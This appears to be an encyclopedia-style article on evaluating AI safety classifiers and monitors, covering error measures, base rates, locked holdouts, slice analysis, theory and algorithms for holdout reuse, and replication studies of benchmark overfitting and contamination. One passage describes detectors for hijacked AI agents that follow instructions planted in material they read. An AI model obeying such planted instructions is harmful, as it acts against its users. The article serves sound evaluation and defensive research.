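# Locked holdout sets and out-of-distribution slices in the evaluation of safety classifiers

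## Safety classifiers, their errors and how their data are divided

A safety classifier is a model that labels text or other input as harmful or harmless. Companies run these models on chatbot prompts and replies and on social media posts, often to block flagged content automatically. Researchers also call them guardrails, guard models, detectors or monitors. Some are language models with billions of parameters, while others are probes, small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input instead of its text.

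Developers evaluate a safety classifier by scoring it on labelled examples. The score can mislead if they tuned the classifier, knowingly or not, to those same examples, or if the examples differ greatly from the inputs the classifier receives in use. The usual guard against tuning is a locked holdout, a test set that has informed no design choice and that developers use only after fixing every choice. To detect the second problem, evaluators score the classifier separately on out-of-distribution slices, which are groups of inputs from sources unlike the training data.

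### From score to decision

A safety classifier can filter the prompts that users send to a chatbot. It gives each prompt a score between 0 and 1, and software compares the score with a threshold that the developers choose, such as 0.8. If the score is higher, the user gets a refusal; otherwise the prompt goes to the chatbot. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful prompts but also more harmless ones.

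Deployed systems are more elaborate but follow the same plan. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe scores every exchange while the model writes its reply. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a larger classifier, and a weighted sum of the two outputs (0.55 for the probe, 0.45 for the classifier) determines whether the system refuses. In a month-long trial on production traffic from December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Many false alarms from the probe are tolerable because an escalation only uses more computing time and does not by itself deny the user an answer.

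Developers often set a threshold according to the rate of false alarms they can tolerate. To compare classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues set each one's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) also sets the threshold from harmless traffic alone, on the grounds that human review capacity limits deployers in practice. This method cannot always reach a low false alarm rate. If 3% of harmless inputs receive the highest possible score, any threshold that flags anything flags at least those 3%.

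### The error measures

The table shows a hypothetical filter's results on two sets of prompts. Half of the prompts in the test set are harmful, compared with one in a thousand in live traffic.

| | Test set of 2,000 | 1,000,000 live prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Harmful, missed | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless, flagged | 20 | 19,980 |
| Harmless, passed | 980 | 979,020 |

The false negative rate is the share of harmful inputs that the filter misses, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Recall is one minus that rate, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the filter flags, 2% in both columns.

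Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are harmful. For the same filter, it is 900 out of 920 (97.8%) on the test set and 900 out of 20,880 (4.3%) on live traffic. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, falls from 0.94 to 0.08. Accuracy, the share of all inputs that the filter labels correctly, rises from 94% to 98%. This rise doesn't show that the filter works better on live traffic, because a filter that never flagged anything would reach 99.9% there.

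AUC measures a classifier's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because AUC measures only the ranking, a classifier with an excellent AUC can still have a badly placed threshold.

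Misses and false alarms do different damage. A miss lets harmful content through. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges cases in which ChatGPT failed to block content it should have blocked, usually because the classifier underestimated its severity. *TWGuard* (2026), a guardrail case study, reports from field deployment that false alarms degrade the user experience and raise maintenance costs. F1 weights misses and false alarms equally, so many evaluations also report a separate rate for each. *TRACE* (2026), a guardrail benchmark, does so for prompts, reasoning traces and final responses.

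### Why rare harm demands a very low false positive rate

Write π for the prevalence of harm (the share of all inputs that are harmful), R for recall and F for the false positive rate. Then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

When π is small, harmless inputs so outnumber harmful ones that F dominates the result. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) works through a case where 0.1% of content is harmful. A million items then contain 1,000 violations, and a false positive rate of 0.1% yields 999 false alarms, so roughly half of all detections are false. But the paper also reports that when experts reviewed the false positives, they typically found material close to the policy line.

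Some harms are rarer still. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain indicators of suicidal ideation or intent, and that 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At 0.01%, a detector with perfect recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% would raise about ten false flags for every true one. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), a report on 21 automated evaluators in production at an educational AI company, found that a false positive rate of 1% was enough to overwhelm the analysts once real failures had become rare.

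Test sets seldom show this, because their makers fill them with harmful examples. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked agents, which are AI agents that follow instructions an attacker planted in the material they read. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. One of the detectors they trained had an AUC of 0.879. At an attack rate of 2%, its precision was 0.076, or 12.2 false alerts for each true one. By the formula above, its precision would drop to about 0.004 if attackers hijacked one session in a thousand. The AUC would stay at 0.879, since the ROC curve does not depend on prevalence. The area under the precision-recall curve, another common summary, does not depend on a threshold but does depend on prevalence,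 so Abbasi and colleagues warn against comparing it across test sets with different shares of attacks.

A detector's false positive rate, and therefore its precision, also depends on which harmless inputs it is tested on. In the same study, precision varied between 0.039 and 0.117 when only the share of harmless sessions that were hard to tell from attacks changed.

### What each part of the data is for

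*Methodology* (Sheldon, 2014) reproduces Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman's standard textbook account of how to divide labelled data. In this account, developers fit the classifier's parameters on the training set and compare candidates on the validation set. The test set should stay in a "vault" until the end of the analysis, when developers use it to estimate the chosen candidate's error. A typical split is 50% for training, 25% for validation and 25% for testing, although no general rule supports those figures.

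Comparing candidates, or model selection, includes choosing an architecture. For the chatbot filter, it also includes choosing the random seed, the checkpoint at which training stopped, the training data, the threshold of 0.8 and, if the filter is itself a language model, its instructions. Developers should use the validation set for all these choices. *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, a set of University of Edinburgh course notes, goes further and says that developers should not even subtract an average computed over the test inputs.

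According to lecture notes from Georgia Tech, if an estimate affects which model the developers pick, the data behind it have become a validation set and the estimate tends to be optimistic. The University of Cambridge's *Dataset splitting* gives the example of a researcher whose method scores 64% on 100 test items, while a rival method scores 68%. The researcher changes a setting, tests again, and reaches 77% after eight experiments. Both methods may actually be right 70% of the time, with each new setting changing only which guesses are lucky. The same problem arises throughout data analysis. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) borrows an example from a cartoon in which jelly beans are tested for a link with acne, and one colour eventually passes because so many are tested.

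Contamination is the presence of test items, or near copies of them, in the training data. It can undermine the split between training and test data even if nobody looks at the test set, and it is an obvious risk when pooling public datasets. Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, pooled 24 public datasets to train small classifiers. They computed a hash of every prompt, a short fingerprint that identical texts share, and deleted any training prompt that matched a test prompt. They also included an optional pass to detect near-duplicates.

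### Locked, frozen and hidden are different properties

"Held-out" can mean several things, and a test set may have one of the following protections without the others.

- It is *locked* if it has informed no choice and the developers score it only after fixing all choices.
- It is *frozen* if its contents cannot change unnoticed.
- It is *hidden* if the developers of the classifier cannot see its contents.

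A public benchmark with a published hash is frozen, so anyone can confirm that the file is the original, but developers can still tune a classifier against it for years. On Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, the test set behind the public leaderboard is hidden but not locked. The University of Edinburgh notes describe how competitors receive scores on this set while they work, and a second test set decides the final ranking. One competitor climbed to second place on the public leaderboard but finished below one of the available baselines because he had gradually fitted his entries to the leaderboard's test set. A file that has sat unopened on a shared drive is locked for as long as nobody uses it, although a colleague could still read it or quietly correct a label.

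A test set kept out of training is still not locked if developers use it to make other choices about the system. Cunningham and colleagues tested their classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers (people who try to break a system in order to test it), and used none of those people's exchanges in training. They then chose the weights for combining pairs of classifiers by minimising the attack success rate on the same test set. The ensemble scores are therefore validation scores, though the bias is probably small, because the team tuned only one number per pair and equal weights did almost as well for the best pair. Cruz Filho and colleagues also kept their reference set of 6,361 prompts out of training, but used it to choose which large guard model would be the "teacher" that labelled the training data. If anything, that choice biases the comparison with the small classifiers in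 the teacher's favour.

A study can also protect only part of its data. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), a study of image classifiers, kept the group labels sealed until the held-out evaluation ended but left the ordinary task labels available. It fixed its selection rules before the test and recorded hashes for a numbered version of the data, distinguishing it from an older, uncorrected one.

These properties need different kinds of evidence. Anyone can recompute a hash to check that a file is unchanged, and an access list shows who could open it. An outsider can learn whether a set has stayed locked only from a complete log or from the developers' word. Locking is also the only one of these protections that nobody can restore, because an owner can withdraw access but cannot undo a decision that someone made after seeing a score.

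### What an overall score averages away

A slice is a part of the test data with a shared property, such as language, topic, length, source or the group of people mentioned. An aggregate metric is one number over the whole set. For recall, the false positive rate and accuracy, a simple identity connects the two:

overall rate = sum over slices of (share of the slice × rate on the slice).

The slices must not overlap and must cover the whole set. Each slice's share is its fraction of the harmful inputs for recall, and of the harmless inputs for the false positive rate.

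Suppose the chatbot filter catches 97% of harmful prompts in one slice, which makes up 98% of the total, and only 20% in the other, which is in a language that the training data barely contain. Overall recall is still 0.98 × 0.97 + 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.9546, or 95.5%. Out of 10,000 harmful prompts, the filter misses 294 in the large slice and 160 in the small one, so 2% of the prompts account for 35% of the misses. If malicious users discover the gap and the small slice grows to a fifth of harmful traffic, overall recall falls to 81.6% without any change to the filter.

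A further decline on the weak slice would also be hard to detect in overall recall. With 1,000 harmful prompts in the test set, the standard error of overall recall is about 0.7 percentage points, but a fall from 20% to zero on the slice would lower overall recall by only 0.4 points. Reporting the slice separately exposes the failure, but with little precision. Catching four of twenty prompts is compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 6% to 44%, so a small slice needs extra examples to give a useful estimate.

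The identity does not hold for every measure. Precision weights each slice by its number of flagged inputs, and F1 weights it by that number plus its number of harmful inputs, so both sets of weights change with the classifier. AUC also compares harmful inputs in one slice with harmless inputs in another, so it is not an average of slice values.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's earlier system had a false positive rate of 1.50% on harmless chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and 26.05% on those from GPQA, a much harder science test. Cunningham and colleagues put that system's refusal rate on production traffic at 0.38%. These figures are consistent because difficult chemistry is a tiny share of what people ask, but a chemist who relied on the chatbot would care mostly about the GPQA rate.

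A slice is out-of-distribution for a classifier when its inputs come from a different source or process than the classifier's training data, so the same slice can be out-of-distribution for one classifier but not another. Long prompts, for example, are out-of-distribution for a probe trained on short ones, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that such probes failed on long inputs. An ordinary test on held-out data from the training sources can miss this drop in performance. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a classifier of malicious prompts had an AUC of 0.997 on held-out data from known sources and 0.912 on sources left out of training.

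*Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), a comparison of safety classifiers, chose its thresholds on validation data and then applied them to 42,899 rows from two benchmarks that were absent from training. The rows included output from models newer than the training pool. The test did not cover other unfamiliar sources.

Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, records two general complaints about benchmark scores, that researchers overfit to the test data over time and that results transfer poorly to the real world. For a safety classifier, the corresponding questions are whether the developers' choices have biased the score and whether the score holds for inputs unlike the training data. Locking a holdout addresses only the first question.

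## The theory of why repeated use spoils a holdout

A classifier's score on a holdout estimates its true accuracy, which is the share of all inputs the same source might produce that it would label correctly. The score differs from the true accuracy by chance, because it depends on which items were drawn for the test. How large the difference can be depends on the number of items and on whether earlier scores on those items influenced the classifier.

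### Classifiers fixed before the test

Take a classifier that its developers finished before anyone scored it on the holdout, and n test items that they drew independently from the source. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, limits the probability that the score misses the true accuracy by more than ε:

P(|score − true accuracy| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

With 2,000 items, the right-hand side equals 5% at ε = 0.030, so the score lies within about 3 percentage points of the true accuracy in at least 95% of such tests. Solving for n gives the test size needed for a given precision, n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²), where δ is the accepted probability of a larger error. A margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence requires about 18,400 items.

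Hoeffding's inequality holds for any classifier, but it gives a wider margin than necessary for a good one. With 2,000 items and a true accuracy of 90%, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of 1.3 points instead of 3. Recall depends only on the harmful items, so a test set with 1,000 of them has a Hoeffding margin of 4.3 points for recall. False positive rates near 0.1% need an exact binomial calculation, since a margin of several points is many times the rate. By that calculation, a classifier must pass about 3,000 harmless inputs with no false alarms before its developers can claim a rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence.

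Developers usually have more than one candidate. If they list k candidates before scoring any of them, the probability that at least one score is off by more than ε is at most the sum of the k separate probabilities (the union bound). Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on leaderboards for machine-learning competitions, give the result as 2k exp(−2nε²). With 2,000 items, the margin widens from 3.0 points for one candidate to 4.6 for 100 and only 5.7 for 10,000, because it grows with the square root of the logarithm of k.

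### The best of 100 candidates

The wider margin matters because developers tend to focus on the highest-scoring candidate. Suppose that 100 candidate filters all have a true accuracy of 90%, make their errors independently of each other, and are scored on the same 500 items. Each score has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or 1.34 points. The largest of 100 independent normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best candidate appears to be about 3.4 points better than it is. (The exact binomial figure is slightly lower.) Its apparent error rate is 6.6% instead of 10%, about a third lower. On fresh items it will still average 90%. With 2,000 test items, the excess would be 1.7 points.

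Real candidates rarely make independent errors. Two checkpoints from one training run mislabel mostly the same prompts, so a lucky draw of test items raises both scores together, and choosing the higher score favors only the luck they do not share. If the errors of every pair of candidates have a correlation of ρ, the winner's excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.8, the 3.4 points become 1.5, and two candidates are both right or both wrong on 96.4% of items, compared with 82% if their errors were independent. The shared luck still affects all 100 scores, as much as it would affect the score of a single classifier.

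In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) measured how often pairs of classifiers were both right or both wrong on the same image. Across 66 models for ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark, the average was 85%, whereas independent errors at the same accuracies would have given 62%. With 50,000 test images, the plain union bound allows up to 257,397 models while keeping the chance that any score is off by more than one percentage point to at most 5%. A refined bound that accounts for similarity allows about four times as many. In an automated search for network designs on CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, the candidates agreed on about 97.5% of items, and the refined bound allowed 10 to 12 times as many models as the plain one.

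Mania and colleagues leave open whether the effect extends beyond image classification. Safety classifiers that share a base model and most of their training data probably make similar errors too. A candidate set that mixes probes with fine-tuned language models may benefit less from the effect.

### When earlier scores shape the next candidate

The argument above assumes that the list of candidates was complete before the first score. In practice, developers score a filter, see that recall rose after they added slang to the training data, keep the change and try more of the same. This is adaptive reuse, and under it the argument no longer holds. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a classifier that does not depend on the test items, but here different items would have produced different scores and perhaps a different classifier. As *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026)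 points out, hiding the test set does not solve this problem.

Counting every candidate that might have arisen repairs the argument. A score on n items takes one of n + 1 values, so if the developers react to scores by a fixed rule, there are up to n + 1 possible second candidates, (n + 1)² possible third candidates, and so on. Mania and colleagues arrive at (n + 1)^(k−1) possibilities for k rounds. The union bound still covers them all, but the margin now grows roughly with √(k/n) instead of √(log k / n), ignoring a logarithmic factor. With 2,000 items, the margin is 13 points for ten rounds, compared with 3.9 for ten candidates fixed in advance. For 100 rounds it is 43 points, which is too wide to be useful.

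Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) that reusing a holdout can produce large errors. They generated 20,000 points with 10,000 random attributes each, labelled every point at random and split the points evenly into a training set and a holdout. Because the labels were random, no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Their simulated analyst kept only attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign on both sets and exceeded a minimum size on each. It then combined the 500 with the largest training correlations into one classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on both the training set and the holdout, but only about 50% on fresh data.

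In this experiment, an attribute unrelated to the label can pass the holdout check only by luck, and the final classifier adds up the luck of 500 attributes. This happens even though each check looks like good practice, because it discards attributes that fail to replicate. Choosing the best of 100 finished candidates, by contrast, exploits the luck of only one. Dwork and colleagues note that cross-validation and the bootstrap, two common ways of reusing data, would not have helped, since the same data would still have been used both to check the attributes and to evaluate the result.

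### Thresholdout

If the damage comes from what developers learn about the holdout, one remedy is to tell them less. Thresholdout, an algorithm by Dwork and colleagues, answers queries about the holdout on the developers' behalf. The developers can use the training set freely. Whoever runs the algorithm sets a tolerance T (the "threshold" of the name, which has nothing to do with a classifier's own threshold), a noise level and a budget B. For each candidate, the algorithm goes through these steps:

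1. It computes the candidate's mean score on the training set and on the holdout.
2. It compares the gap between the two means with T, adding random noise to the comparison.
3. If the gap is smaller, it returns the training mean, so the developers learn only that the holdout roughly agrees.
4. If the gap is larger, it returns the holdout mean plus fresh noise and reduces B by one.
5. Once B reaches zero, it stops answering.

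The noise ensures that no single holdout item has much influence on the answers, a property called differential privacy. Dwork and colleagues prove that this prevents an analyst from fitting candidates closely to the particular holdout items. Candidates whose training scores roughly match their holdout scores use none of the budget. The number of queries can therefore be exponential in the size of the holdout, as long as the number of overfitted candidates grows more slowly than the square of that size.

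With T = 0.04 and a noise level of 0.01, Thresholdout prevented overfitting to the holdout in the experiment on random labels. The accuracy it reported was off by up to 0.04, which is within the tolerance. In a second experiment, where 20 of the 10,000 attributes carried a weak signal, the analyst still found a good classifier.

Those settings are laxer than the proof requires. The proof's constants are so large that, for 100 queries, a budget of ten and answers within five points at 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 55 million holdout items. A fresh test set for every query would take 166,000 items in total. By the same formulas, Thresholdout needs less data than fresh test sets only above roughly 3,000 queries per unit of budget. Dwork and colleagues do not intend the constants for direct application, and their experiment suggests that far smaller holdouts can work. But a team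 that uses a smaller holdout is relying on that experiment and has no proof for its own case.

When a classifier based on a large language model fits its training data almost perfectly, the gap between its training and holdout scores will usually exceed the tolerance, and the budget will soon run out. The theorem permits other sources for the initial estimate, so a validation set could replace the training set.

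### The Ladder and the overfitting meter

The organiser of a competition needs an accurate score only for the best entry so far. Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, takes advantage of this. If a new score beats the previous best by more than a fixed step, such as one point, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it repeats the previous best.

An error rate can fall by a full percentage point at most 100 times, and in all the remaining rounds the participants see a number they already knew, so the union bound has far fewer possible histories to cover. The error of the published score is of order (log k / n)^(1/3), up to small factors, whereas with ordinary score reporting it can reach √(k/n). Blum and Hardt simulated a deliberate attempt to inflate scores on 4,000 random labels. The score was strongly biased under ordinary reporting but only slightly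 biased under the Ladder. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality, and the Ladder's ranking was nearly the same as Kaggle's. Both tests used a variant of the Ladder that sets its step size by a significance test.

The Ladder can give this guarantee because it does not estimate the scores of most candidates. Under a standard assumption about computational hardness, no efficient algorithm can use a test set of size n to give accurate estimates for more than about n² adaptively chosen candidates. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) introduced a randomised version whose error shrinks with test size as n^(−0.4) rather than n^(−1/3). The protection is weaker when participants have several accounts. In the analysis in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the required test size grows in proportion to the number of accounts and to the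 inverse cube of the permitted error, so halving the error takes eight times as much data.

*Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (Hubis, Wu and Zhang, 2019) describes a system that shows developers the whole validation set but encrypts the test set. Developers first state how many versions they plan to test, and the system calculates how many test items that requires. For each version, it then returns one of a few signals, typically five. Each signal stands for a range of the gap between validation and test accuracy, such as 0 to 5 points. With five signals, a developer can react to a result in only five ways, compared with 2,001 for an exact score on 2,000 items.

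For ten versions, a tolerance of one point and 99% confidence, this meter needs 108,000 test items. A variant that shows only the worst signal so far needs 66,000, because a signal that can only get worse has fewer possible histories. Using a fresh test set for each of the ten versions would take 380,000 items in total, while testing ten versions fixed in advance would take 38,000. After the planned number of versions, the system requests a new test set, and the developers can use the old one as development data.

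The table applies the published formulas to the case of 100 candidates, with a margin of five points at 95% confidence. The first row covers a single classifier for comparison.

| What the developers learn | Test items needed |
|---|---|
| One score for one finished classifier | 740 |
| 100 scores for candidates fixed in advance | 1,660 |
| The worst of five signals so far (ease.ml/meter) | 4,400 |
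| One of five signals per candidate (ease.ml/meter) | 33,000 |
| Exact scores, with a fresh test set for each candidate | 166,000 |
| Exact scores, always on the same test set | 247,000 |
| The best score so far (the Ladder) | 283,000 |
| Training scores, with up to ten noisy corrections (Thresholdout) | 55 million |

For exact scores, reusing one large test set has a weaker guarantee than splitting the same data into 100 small sets and using each once. The Ladder needs more data than fresh test sets in this comparison, but its requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, and from about 170 candidates it needs less. The methods in these rows also provide different information. For instance, the meter's signals don't show which of two versions is more accurate.

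Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, limit the feedback to whether a candidate passes or fails a criterion set in advance. If the developers stop at the first pass, every earlier result was a fail, so they could in principle have produced the same list of candidates without using the holdout, by assuming each time that the latest one had failed. The union bound for a fixed list therefore applies, and 1,660 items are enough for the case in the table. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) uses similar accounting for AI agents that repeatedly test modified versions of themselves on one benchmark. Its method, REUSE, reveals only whether a version is accepted and divides a total allowance for error among all possible sequences of decisions.

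Reporting results by slice has the opposite effect, because each query then returns several scores, each based on fewer items. For 100 candidates fixed in advance and ten slices of 200 items each, the union bound has to cover 1,000 scores, and the margin for each is 16 points.

### Locking as a budget of one query

A locked holdout is the simplest case of limited feedback, because the developers query it only once, after making all their choices. There are no earlier answers to account for, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly and 2,000 items again give a margin of 3 points. This requires no noise or special algorithm, and it holds however the developers arrived at the classifier. Even if they overfitted badly to the validation set, the locked score is still an unbiased estimate of the classifier's accuracy on the source of the holdout.

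If a poor locked score prompts developers to repair a filter, they need a new locked set to test the repaired version. Nakkiran and Błasiok call this arrangement the naive holdout and argue that it is impractical where data are expensive, because the number of tests grows only in proportion to the data collected.

Developers can plan for several tries by dividing the holdout beforehand. A holdout of 10,000 items gives a margin of 1.4 points if it is used once. Splitting it into five locked sets of 2,000 allows five tries, with a margin of 3.6 points that holds for all five together. Developers can also score several finished candidates in one session and accept the wider margin given by the union bound. But if they choose the winner by those scores, they need other data to get an unbiased score for it. A company could instead write a larger query budget into its access rules and use the formulas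 above to calculate the test size needed.

### What the bounds assume

The bounds assume that the test items are drawn independently and that future inputs come from the same source. Both assumptions are doubtful for safety classifiers. If red-teamers wrote 2,000 prompts by varying 50 templates, a filter will tend to get all versions of a template right or all of them wrong. If this always happens, the set provides no more information than 50 independent prompts, for which the Hoeffding margin is 19 points.

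A change in the inputs can do more harm than any of the selection effects above. In the earlier example of a filter that was weak in one language, a larger holdout from the old traffic would have given a more precise estimate of the old recall but no warning that it would later fall. Hubis and colleagues list the same limitation for their meter, which assumes that data distributions do not drift and that users can draw new samples at any time.

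The bounds are, however, pessimistic estimates of the harm from reuse. They hold even for an analyst who exploits every digit of every score, and most developers use much less. Blum and Hardt observe that analysts who check only whether a new version is well above the previous best are in effect running the Ladder by hand. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) develops an explanation based on compression for AI agents that do machine-learning research. The idea is that a model specified by a short description can contain only a little information about the test set.

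Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, cited by Mania and colleagues, found that having many possible labels limits the bias that reusing a holdout can create. This protection is weaker for most safety classifiers, which choose between two labels, than for ImageNet models, which choose among 1,000. Evidence about the actual damage from reuse comes mainly from image benchmarks like ImageNet. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes tuning on test data as common practice, yet replications with fresh data have often found less overfitting than the worst case allows.

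## Replications of reused benchmarks with fresh test data

To find out how much reuse has inflated a benchmark's scores, researchers can build a second test set using the original procedure and score existing models on it. Nobody could have tuned those models to the new items. Researchers then check how far the scores fall and whether the models' ranking changes.

A fall is ambiguous on its own. In the best-known replication, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split it into three parts. In terms of accuracy:

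old score − new score = (old score − true accuracy on the old source) + (true accuracy on the old source − true accuracy on the new source) + (true accuracy on the new source − new score).

The first part contains any effect of tuning to the old test items. The second is a difference in difficulty between the two collections. The third is sampling error in the new test set, which is at most about one percentage point for 10,000 items at 95% confidence. One model's scores aren't enough to separate the first two parts, but scores from a long series of models can help. If years of tuning had inflated the scores, recent models' scores should drop the most, because their developers had the most earlier results to learn from.

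### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

For CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues built a new test set of 2,000 images from the same larger collection as the original, and two of the researchers did the labelling that students had done for the original. For ImageNet, they built a new test set of 10,000 images from photos uploaded to Flickr in a similar period, and gave crowd workers nearly the original instructions.

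Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. But the ranking barely changed. That model moved from first place to third, the model previously in fourth place moved to first, and AlexNet, from 2012, stayed 64th. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018), an earlier test on CIFAR-10 alone, found drops of 4 to 10 points, with smaller drops for newer models.

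Accuracy on the new test set is close to a linear function of accuracy on the old one, with a slope of 1.69 for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for ImageNet. Each point gained on the old test set therefore came with more than one point on the new one. Tuning to the old items should have produced a slope below 1.

The slope depends on the scale, so it is less decisive than it looks. On CIFAR-10, the best model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while a weaker model's less than doubled, from 14.4% to 26.9%. By that measure, the best model declined more. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model that avoids this problem, in which each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between them. If difficulties follow a normal distribution and the new images are harder by a fixed amount, every classifier's accuracy should shift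 by the same distance once it is converted to a position on the normal curve (the probit scale). The published CIFAR-10 figures fit this closely, with a shift of about 0.45 for both the best model and the weaker one. On ImageNet, the shift ranges from about 0.32 to 0.36 among the models in the paper's summary.

Harder images therefore explain the results well, and an experiment on ImageNet showed how easily they can enter a test set. At least ten workers judged each candidate image, and the researchers recorded what share of them selected it as an example of its class. They then built three test sets from the same pool of photos:

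| How the researchers chose images | Average share of workers selecting an image | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original set's selection rates | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At random from those with a rate of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest rates in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

The researchers removed incorrect labels from all three sets, yet average accuracy still differed by 14 points. The original images had an average rate of 71%, so even the set built to match them was harder in some way that the rate did not capture. Ten judgements also give only a rough estimate of how clear an image is, so sets matched on that estimate can still differ in clarity.

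This design cannot rule out a drop in accuracy from test set reuse that is the same for every model. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this and say that testing for it would probably require new items from exactly the original distribution.

### Kaggle competitions

Kaggle competitions provide nearly fresh test data from the same distribution, because the public test set and the private one used for the final ranking are usually random parts of a single set. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. When the split is random, a public score higher than the private one points to adaptive reuse of the public set or chance.

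They looked most closely at the 34 competitions that used accuracy. In all but one, whose split was not random, public and private accuracy were nearly equal across the whole range of submissions. Among the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, public and private accuracy differed noticeably in two of the four largest competitions, by about one point. In one of those two, the private scores were higher.

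Roelofs and colleagues still found traces of overfitting when they calculated how often a random split would produce a gap as large as the observed one. Improbably large gaps were most common among the top submissions and least common among teams' first submissions, as expected if adaptive reuse causes overfitting. With large test sets, however, a gap can be statistically significant but too small to matter.

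Five competitions had much larger average gaps. One was the competition with the non-random split, and three had a public or private test set of only 90 to 209 items. The fifth had about 4,000 items, but they were brain recordings from seven people, so the effective sample was far smaller. The researchers suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum to guard against adaptive overfitting, but call for broader evidence before this is treated as a rule. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a later review of the platform, also found that public and private scores generally move together, with considerable variance.

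Prominent benchmarks still use small hidden test sets. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of the ARC Prize, an abstract-puzzle competition, acknowledged that by 2024 participants had received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. Even if participants had fixed all their entries in advance, the union bound would leave a margin of 25 points.

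### Language models and contamination

Image models in these replications mostly learned from a standard training set, while language models learn from large amounts of web text that may include the test questions. For language models, fresh questions therefore test for contamination as well as adaptive reuse.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, a new set of problems modelled on the widely used GSM8k. Accuracy was up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k, and several model families did worse on the new problems at almost every size. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8k's problems word for word also tended to have larger drops, which suggests memorisation. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop in accuracy.

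In the newest broad comparison, *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) separated contamination's effect on scores from its effect on rankings. They compared 47 public models' answers to 3,691 items from four benchmarks with the same models' answers to paraphrases of those items. They assumed that a model with the relevant skill should answer both versions correctly, but a model that had memorised an item would do better on the original wording. The rankings on the two versions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. With newly written items instead of paraphrases, the correlation was 0.972.

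Xiao and Cheng also reported results for models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test items. On average, training on a test set raised accuracy on the original wording by 18.7 points relative to the paraphrases, after correction for the same gap in an uncontaminated model. Two of the contaminated models fell 10 and 17 places in the ranking on the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K when paraphrases replaced the original wording. The method can therefore detect contamination that changes a ranking. It missed models trained on the paraphrases themselves, but the newly written items revealed that contamination.

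On HellaSwag, a benchmark where models choose the ending of a short passage, even the uncontaminated models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases, because rewording the endings had made the items harder. Without the correction from a clean reference model, this drop would have looked like widespread contamination.

The same correction limits the conclusions about public models. The reference model was Llama 2, an open model from Meta, so the comparison cannot detect any contamination that the public models share with it. The data also come from a 2024 release that covers older models such as Llama 3 and Qwen1.5. The finding that rankings hold is better supported than any estimate of how much contamination has inflated typical scores.

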